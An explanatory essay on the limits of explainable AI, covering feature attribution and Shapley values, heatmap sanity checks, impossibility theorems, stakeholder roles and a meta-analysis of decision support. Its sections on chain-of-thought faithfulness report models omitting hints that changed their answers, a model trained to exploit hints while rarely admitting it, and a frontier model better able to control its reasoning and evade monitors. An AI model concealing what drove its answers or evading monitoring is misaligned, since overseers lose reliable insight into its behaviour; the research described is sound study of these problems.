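# How useful are explanations of AI systems? Limits, audiences and placement

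## What is an explanation of an AI system, and who might want one?

An explanation of an AI system gives a person an account of why the system produced an output or took an action. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know which facts counted against it. When a hospital's software flags a scan, the radiologist may want to know what in the scan caused the flag. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for producing such explanations.

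People have wanted explanations of AI systems for about as long as AI has had practical applications. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this wish back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. Programs of that generation ran on rules that people had written, so an engineer could print the chain of rules behind any answer. Although these traces showed every step, developers found them hard to interpret, and subject experts did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own, according to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018).

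### What makes a system opaque

With machine learning, there are no longer even rules to print. Engineers choose a network's general design, its training data and the learning procedure, but the procedure sets the weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. A system is opaque, or a "black box", when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

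Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque in practice when there is too much to follow. An engineer who understands neural networks well may be unable to work through one because it has too many connections, or may find that a retrained version has replaced the model before the review ends. Opacity in principle is worse, because no human, not even the developer, is in a position to understand the system. The mathematics behind it may be unknown, or its layers may have no meaning that people can identify. Some systems can also rewrite their own programs while they run, so nobody can establish afterwards which code was running. Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

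It may be too strong to call neural networks opaque in principle. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a mathematical sense in which they are fully transparent, since anyone with the weights and a computer can reproduce every output. People can't yet interpret the formula in terms of the things it is about, such as loans, tumours or trucks, but researchers may yet find ways to do so. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose analysis of computer simulations brought the idea of opacity into this literature, also allowed that some systems may be impossible for a person to know. But *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that Humphreys meant practical impossibility, which depends on a person's time, money and computing power and which better tools can therefore reduce.

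Humphreys's definition also makes opacity relative. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. The same system can therefore be opaque to its user but not to its developer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls this perspectival opacity, and adds that it can come simply from restricted access to the model. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes cases by who lacks the knowledge: the people whose data go into the system, the analysts who run it, or analysts who could not know even if they tried. If a bank keeps its scoring formula secret, for example, the model is opaque to applicants even though the bank's own staff may understand it completely.

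### Kinds of explanation

An explanation can cover one output, such as why the software flagged a particular scan (a local explanation), or the whole model (a global explanation). Global explanations vary widely in depth. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) count both Google's simple overview of how its search works and the handover of source code and training data in a lawsuit as global explanations.

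Feature attribution is a very common kind of local explanation. It scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap that is brighter where the score is higher. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's output. It divides responsibility for the output among the units in the layer below, based on how active each unit was and how strong its connections are, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Another method, LIME, does not use the network's internal workings. It varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the network's behaviour around that one input. The two methods produce pictures that look much alike, and Preece and colleagues want users to know when they are looking at an approximation of the model.

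A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the hundred most important features. It would be more useful to tell the applicant that the system would have accepted the application if their income had been $200 higher. But several counterfactuals can fit the same rejection, and whoever supplies the explanation chooses which to give. In another of their examples, the bank tells an applicant to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less, but does not mention that the model would have approved a man with the same file.

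Example-based explanations show similar past cases beside the new one and let the reader compare them. A radiologist might see earlier X-rays that the model classed as showing a collapsed lung, next to others it classed as clear. Experts in many subjects have long favoured this kind of explanation, perhaps because they already compare cases in their work.

A person can read some models directly, such as a decision tree with a few branches or a short list of rules, so they need no separate explanation. Preece and colleagues conclude that full transparency is unrealistic for anything beyond small models like these.

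Language models have added written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text the model produces before its answer. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but an odd one, because the model generates it the same way it generates the answer. Other researchers look inside a network for units that respond to something they can name. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a system whose builders matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The software could then use neural activity to write that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Readers cannot tell from the form of any of these kinds of explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output.

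### One vehicle, five questions

Suppose a drone photographs a road, and a detector labels one of the vehicles as military. The Australian Army Research Centre calls this kind of software "vision AI" and notes that there is little empirical evidence for the common assumption that its labels reduce error. Suppose the detector also provides a heatmap, with the brightest patch over the vehicle's cargo bed.

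The engineer who built the detector wants to know whether it marks other vehicles like this one and, if the mark is wrong, what to change in the training data or the network. The operator at the screen needs to know, more urgently, whether the mark is reliable in this light and from this height. The commander wants to know how often the detector errs in such conditions, and whether the mark and the other intelligence together justify a strike. If the strike turns out to have been a mistake, an accident investigator asks what the detector's output was at the time, which version was running, and what the people involved saw and did. The vehicle's owner, if still alive, asks why that vehicle was hit and who is responsible.

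The heatmap helps the engineer most. A bright patch on the road surface would have suggested a fault worth investigating, though a single image cannot show whether a fault is general. A bright cargo bed is little help to the operator, because both military and farm trucks have cargo beds, so the same heatmap fits a correct mark and a wrong one. The heatmap doesn't give the commander an error rate. The investigator needs the record from the moment of the decision, because a heatmap computed months later from a retrained detector would describe a different system. The owner can see which pixels scored high, but not what difference in the vehicle would have prevented the mark.

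Zednik gives an example, probably apocryphal, in which one heatmap would serve several of these people. A neural network learned to separate friendly tanks from enemy tanks, but only because the friendly ones were photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds, which would have helped both the officer deciding whether to shoot and a war-crimes examiner afterwards. But this is an easy case for heatmaps, because the fault is large and the highlighted pixels look like something everyone can name. Machine learning often picks up features that people cannot recognise or label, and Zednik accepts that heatmaps are of limited use there.

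The audiences for an explanation differ in how much time they have as much as in what they know. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, and needs to know it immediately. An engineer would need more than that fact to debug the car, and an investigator could use a detailed log to reconstruct the failure, but a driver with a second or two to brake would have no time to read one.

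### Six roles and a layered explanation

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) used observations like these to define six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system.

| Role | What the person does | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns the system | The engineer and the manufacturer |
| Operator | Gives the system inputs and receives its outputs | The person at the screen |
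| Executor | Makes decisions that draw on the outputs | The commander |
| Decision subject | Bears the effects of the decision | The vehicle's owner |
| Data subject | Supplied personal data for training, knowingly or not | People identifiable in the training images |
| Examiner | Tests, audits or investigates the system | The accident investigator |

One of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios resembles the drone case. In an operation to kill or capture a target, military analysts are the operators, the mission commander is the executor, and the jurors of a later tribunal are the examiners. One person can hold several roles, as someone planning a route on a phone does. The roles can also be hard to assign. When a doctor takes a program's advice, they debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient is the executor, since the doctor recommends a treatment and the patient chooses it.

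The scheme is most useful for showing where people's interests conflict. A loan applicant may want to understand the score in order to game it, and the target of a military operation would like to know how to avoid detection. An explanation good enough for an innocent owner to contest the mark could also help an enemy disguise a truck. Examiners need the system to store its past explanations or regenerate them exactly, which is expensive, and hard if the model keeps learning from new data.

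Zednik sorts the same roles by the question each person asks. Operators mostly ask what the system does. Executors, examiners and subjects ask why, and they can often find the answer in the world the data came from rather than inside the machine. Asking only what the system does suits a bank teller who types in a date of birth, but it suits the drone operator less well, because he or she also has to judge whether a mark is right. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects more broadly that lists of roles treat people as fixed in one role and confuse what they know with what they need. An auditor who knows little about machine learning may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer. This objection seems right, and it makes the roles a shorthand for who faces which decision, though the details still have to be filled in for each case.

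Preece and colleagues, largely the same group of researchers, then asked whether a single explanation could serve everyone. They described a layered explanation that lets each reader open the layers he or she needs. The bottom layer, traceability, ties the explanation to the model's internal states and is meant mainly for developers and theorists. The middle layer, justification, connects the input to the output in terms that users understand. The top layer, assurance, refers to policy and gives reasons to be confident that the system behaves properly in general. For a wildlife camera that labels an animal a gorilla, the layers from bottom to top would be a heatmap, a note of which gorilla features it highlights, and examples showing that the system does not label humans as gorillas.

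Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, applied the layered approach to military surveillance. In their example, software watching a public market detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. Audio from the market contains rhythmic chanting, and together the video and audio suggest a harmless local dance. The layers would hold the movements and sounds behind the alert, the inference about their meaning, and a check that both the harmless and the aggressive readings were considered. The design is neat, but in the version they discuss, an experienced person recognises the dance from local knowledge. The machine's role was to show that person the video and audio, and it is not obvious that the layers would have added much.

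### DARPA's programme and the measure of success

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, popularised the term XAI with a four-year programme that began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The programme aimed to produce models that people can understand and that still perform well, and to help users trust the systems appropriately. The field has kept both aims. Appropriate trust is more demanding than trust alone, because users must rely on a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The first aim was a response to a supposed trade-off in which the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph they call notional.

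They had a firmer plan for evaluation, which was to compare people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and to add a control group using a standard system that could not explain its outputs. Researchers would score users' satisfaction separately from their understanding of the system, their performance at the task, and their ability to tell when to trust the system.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's 2021 talk on the programme's results, reported on user studies with 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom took part without supervision on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable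 in unusual cases. Turek presented these findings as takeaways, without effect sizes, so it is unclear how large any benefit was. In one study, radiologists who saw example-based explanations of a collapsed-lung classifier could predict the classifier's output better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned about the classifier, which does not mean that they made better diagnoses.

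Satisfaction is also a poor guide because people can be satisfied by empty explanations. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept an empty reason as long as it has the form of a reason. A system can therefore gain trust it doesn't deserve. Technical scores don't solve this problem. At a 2025 seminar recorded in Dagstuhl's *Explainability in Focus*, the computer scientist Simone Stumpf recalled that the original vision in 2016 was an explanation useful to someone without AI knowledge. Researchers now have many technical measures, such as complexity and consistency, but they define and apply them in different ways.

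Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a measure closer to that vision, which values an explanation by the improvement it enables on a specified decision task. They distinguish the best performance anyone could reach with the explanation, the part of the possible gain that people's own judgement does not already supply, and the actual effect of giving people the explanation. If drone operators classify 80 vehicles in 100 correctly with the detector's marks alone, and 82 with heatmaps added, the actual effect is two more correct classifications per hundred, however much the operators like the heatmaps. Better training or a better display might increase that gain if an ideal reader could reach 90 with the same heatmaps, but not if the ideal reader could reach only 82.

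An explanation's usefulness must be judged separately for each person, because their tasks differ. The engineer needs to repair the detector, while the owner needs to contest a decision that someone else has already made. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that the practical value of explanations depends on where in a system people implement them and for whom.

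## Does an explanation show what the system actually did?

An explanation that is wrong about the system can mislead all of these people. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that cites employment stability when it rejects an applicant, although its model does not use it. The applicant might stay in a job they dislike for two more years and then be rejected again. An engineer would look for faults in the wrong place, and a court would examine a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Probably nobody would notice the error, because lenders do tend to prefer people with steady jobs.

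It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful because there is usually no independent record of what produced the output, and such a record would make the explanation unnecessary. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They prove what a method can reveal, scramble a network to see whether its explanations change, or edit the input to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

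### How the Shapley value divides an output

Feature attribution methods produce scores with exact definitions. SHAP, one of the most common, builds on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats a model's features as the members and its output as the earnings.

The calculation starts from a baseline, which is a reference input such as an average customer. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and records how much the output moves at each switch. The size of a move can depend on the order of the switches, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the formula is

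$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The square bracket is therefore the change in output when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

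Suppose a bank scores applicants with this rule, where income is in thousands of dollars a month and years means years in the current job:

score = 2 × income + years + income × years

The last term is an interaction, because each extra year adds more to the score when the income is higher. An applicant with an income of 3 and four years in the job scores 6 + 4 + 12 = 22. The baseline is an applicant with no income and no years in the job, who scores 0. If income changes first from the baseline to the applicant's value, the score goes from 0 to 6 and then to 22, so income adds 6 and years add 16. If years change first, the score goes from 0 to 4 and then to 22, so years add 4 and income adds 18. Averaged over the two orders, income adds 12 and years add 10.

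The baseline could instead be a typical applicant with an income of 2 and six years in the job, who also scores 22. The table gives the scores used in the calculation under each baseline.

| Features set to the applicant's values | Blank baseline | Typical baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Income only | 6 | 30 |
| Years only | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 22 | 22 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **12** | **7** |
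| **Shapley value of years** | **10** | **−7** |

The applicant's four years in the job have gone from ten points in favour to seven points against, although the bank has not changed its rule. Both calculations are correct. The first compares the applicant with someone who has no job history, and the second with someone who has been in the job two years longer. The applicant most likely wants to know the effect of staying another year, which neither result shows. Another year would add four points whichever baseline is used.

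SHAP usually takes its baseline from the training data, so two banks that use the same rule but have different customers could give the same applicant different explanations. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, so the software estimates the values from a random sample. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs with different random seeds can then produce different lists of important features for the same decision.

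### Heatmaps that fit the wrong answer

Another difficulty is that an image classifier's heatmaps can look alike for right and wrong labels. The classifier gives a score to every label it has, so software can draw a heatmap for any of them, including absurd ones. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, shows a photograph of a dog with nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", both highlighting the dog.

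The husky heatmap shows which pixels matter to the score, but not how the network uses them. In this case, the same pixels would have justified calling the animal a flute equally well. Someone who saw only the husky heatmap would probably still find it convincing, because a person would look at the dog too.

A year earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had tried a cruder test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on the learning should change a great deal. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each pixel changes, did change. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation barely changed and still traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would.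 The test can only rule methods out, because a heatmap that changes with the weights may still mislead people about a working network.

Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which features mattered most to the same prediction, in what order, and with what sign. Data scientists told them that they ran into such disagreements at work and had no principled way to resolve them, so they often chose a method they liked. The bank example suggests why resolving them is hard. Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, and a user who sees only the scores can't tell what each one measured.

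### What no attribution score can guarantee

Better software will not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on what a large family of methods can reveal. The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature, such as whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score or whether the hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two possible answers.

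The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline, as 12 and 10 add up to 22 above. In a linear method, when a model adds together a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another common method, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

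There are two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the small range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour the user might be asking about with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The result is then

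$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the user answers yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance that they answer no when the truth is no. Each is the worst case across all models in the family. A coin flip scores one half on both, and a person who always answers yes scores one on sensitivity and zero on specificity. The theorem means that no way of reading the attribution scores can guarantee a better combination than these.

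The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, say income. Completeness then requires the attribution score to equal the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the baseline. Two models can both output 22 at the applicant's income, even if one's output rises with income near that point and the other's falls. Changing each model's outputs at incomes far from the applicant's can make its average over the baseline 22 as well. Income then gets an attribution score of zero in both models, although a raise would help the applicant under one and hurt them under the other. Changing those distant outputs differently can produce any other attribution score. Because of linearity, the same construction works in a model with many features.

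Scores are therefore commonly misread in two ways. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Nor does a negative score imply that raising the feature would lower the output. In the bank's rule, years in the job scored minus seven, although more years always help. Bilodeau and colleagues found that published medical research had treated scores near zero as evidence of no effect. The research used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria a clinical trial could drop, on the grounds that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

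Training on real data may seldom produce such awkwardly bent curves, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond this worst case. They proved that for a very simple family of one-feature curves, with a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result may be too pessimistic about heatmaps, since it tested individual pixels and people look at whole regions, but that concern doesn't apply to the results on tables.

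Some methods still work despite the theorem. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and run it again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The bank could enter five years instead of four and see the score rise from 22 to 26. This is simpler than a Shapley value and answers the applicant's question, but the applicant needs the bank's help to do it.

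*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a related proof, verified by the proof-checking program Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. When two features carry nearly the same information, as income and job grade might, two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other on grade. A stable ranking, which stays the same for both models, must be wrong about one of them. Ranking the features as tied would avoid this error, but the ranking would then be incomplete because it wouldn't order every pair. A bank that retrains its model each quarter could therefore send the same applicant a different main reason each time, even if the model predicts repayment equally well.

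### Planted hints and written reasoning

Written reasoning doesn't require choosing a baseline, and anyone can read it. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so length and detail are not signs of honesty. In a separate test, Anthropic's researchers rewarded a model during training for exploiting hints. It learned to exploit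 them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on twelve newer or similar models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 exam questions, most of them at university level or above, and always hinted at a wrong answer. Across 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied little with model size but a good deal with the hint.

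| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data include an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The low figures near the top of the table are the worrying ones, because people give language models their own opinions and earlier conversations far more often than stolen answer keys.

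These rates do not show that models have become more honest, even though they are much better than the 2025 ones. Young's test gave DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name, but his hints were more explicit, his definition of an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated. The rate also depends on the scoring method. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The lowest figure came from a judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the most generous method and seventh under the strictest. The test design also adds some noise, since a model wavering between two answers might have switched without the hint.

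In Young's data, the gap between how often models mention the hint in their reasoning and in their final answers is too large to be explained by scoring. A rough keyword count found words about the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may omit it because they are short and leave out most things. Whatever the reason, many people read only the final answer, so they miss any mention of the hint that appears only in the reasoning.

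Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach. A network's computation takes a huge number of small parallel steps, so any short text about it has to leave things out, and a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested this mainly on small models by sampling the reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in sixteen attempts nearly 90% of the time, while the other two did so less than half the time. When the hint was hidden data or a visual mark beside the answer, extra attempts hardly made a mention more likely. They also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers whose reasoning had failed the hint test, so the reasoning had evidently influenced those answers even though it never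 mentioned the hint.

This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning is just a story made up afterwards. But it is less comforting for readers, because they normally see one piece of reasoning rather than sixteen. If that piece leaves out what changed the answer, they will misjudge the answer whether we call the text unfaithful or incomplete.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways written reasoning can fail to show how a model reached its answer, each of which needs a different test. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification, which researchers can detect by planting hints. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the text describes something else. Researchers test for this by altering or removing the text and checking whether performance drops. Or the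 model may encode information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing the text would make its answers worse.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. Models sometimes gave the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that required opposite answers, and changed their argument each time to support it. Each argument can look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the other.

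### Can an explanation predict what the system does next?

Hint tests may tell researchers less and less as models improve, because a capable model is harder to mislead with a hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured something else. If an explanation reports how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and asked each for a decision and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the decision on a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

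$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy. In the actual results, explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain information about the model itself, and not just general knowledge about heart disease or staff turnover.

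But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and killed the men, so the stated principle can't have decided its choice. This example suggests a hidden bias, but that was not the usual pattern. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when the cases differed in education or occupation, and no more common when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features.

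The observers in that study were machines. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that an explanation stating a criterion the model later applies can help people predict what the model will do. A persuasive explanation can distract them if it has little bearing on the next case.

Prediction can also test a single explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as a claim that a specific edit to the input would change the output, and then makes the edit. In one example, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was asked to describe code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the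 original names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The explanation does not describe the network's internal workings, but unlike most explanations, it gives a tested cause of the error.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that look inside the network, using Gemma and a smaller model. They gave the tools' output to another AI system, which had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the feature in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The output of one tool explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Still, the result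 suggests that a list of what is active inside a network is not yet enough to explain what the network did.

The written reasoning of some leading models has become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Much of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what the model can do more than what it ordinarily does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar weakening in its own pre-release tests. But Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in its more powerful models. Outsiders can't easily compare the companies, because none of the three companies that Davies and Bearman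 audited publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically.

### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

Some readers may not need a faithful explanation. Suppose software flags a chest X-ray and its explanation points to a faint line near the edge of the lung. If the radiologist looks there and sees a collapsed lung, it matters little for this patient whether the network used that line or something else. The explanation worked as a tip, and people can act on a tip from an unreliable source if they can check it. The same applies when a language model gives a proof or cites a document, because the reader can check either one.

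This defence covers questions about the patient but not about the software. Suppose the network had actually responded to a watermark that one hospital prints on its scans. The radiologist's check would succeed, and the hospital might reasonably conclude that the software recognises collapsed lungs. But the software could fail on scans from another hospital, where the watermark is missing. Anyone who wants to know whether a system will work elsewhere, or whether it treated two people differently because of their sex, needs to know what information it actually used.

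The defence also works only if the evidence can settle the question, and the highlighted cargo bed in the drone example could not. A system with the wrong answer can often point to something real that fits that answer, and a reader who checks only that will become more confident in the mistake. Martens and colleagues describe an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand a model's logic because the explanation agrees with what they already thought. Wood similarly worries that soldiers may assume a system is less likely to make mistakes simply because it can explain itself.

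The rejected loan applicant is in the worst position to check the explanation. If the bank cites employment stability, the applicant can confirm having held three jobs in two years, but that doesn't show whether the model used this fact. Only a test of the model could show that, and the bank controls the model.

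## Do explanations help people who decide with AI advice?

A radiologist or a loan officer is in a better position than the rejected applicant because they can examine the case and overrule the software. Their software is a decision support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. These users mainly need explanations to help them make more correct decisions, which researchers can count.

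If loan officers who see AI recommendations with explanations make better decisions than officers working alone, the improvement may come entirely from the recommendations. Comparing them with officers who see the same recommendations without explanations is a better test of whether the explanations help.

### A small gain over unexplained advice

Haag (2026) made both comparisons in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In every experiment, people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag excluded experiments in which the same person worked both with and without explanations, because practice could distort the comparison.

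The results are standardised mean differences (SMDs). An SMD is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which puts results from different tasks on one scale.

| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no advice (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
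| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, feature attribution only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, example-based explanations only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactual explanations only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

An SMD of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with advice and explanations has about a 64% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person with neither. For an SMD of 0.09, the chance is about 52.5%, where 50% would mean no effect. Both percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in a hundred.

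Most of the improvement clearly comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 gives only a rough estimate of the advice's contribution, 0.43, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

Even the pooled SMD of 0.09 is probably too high, because the experiments at highest risk of bias had the largest gains. Haag rated each experiment for problems such as unclear randomisation, selective reporting and participants dropped after the fact. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the experiments at low risk had an average SMD of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Those with some concerns had 0.11, and those at high risk had 0.28. Removing only the high-risk experiments lowers the pooled estimate to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

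In the kinds of task that researchers have usually tested, explanations mostly seem to do little, with a few exceptions. An average near zero could hide large benefits in some places and large harm in others, so the variation between results matters too. Haag estimated that about half of the variation in this comparison was real, rather than the noise expected from limited samples, compared with 86% in the comparison with no advice. But most of the disagreement about explanations came from five unusual results. Without them, the real share fell to 15%, while the average stayed almost the same, at 0.10.

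The type of explanation doesn't account for those exceptions. Feature attribution is the only type whose interval excludes zero, but the three types did not differ significantly from one another, and the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide. Their ranking can also differ between individual experiments. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. Feature attribution did not make them more accurate than other kinds of assistance did. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, mainly when the AI was right, although people found them harder to understand.

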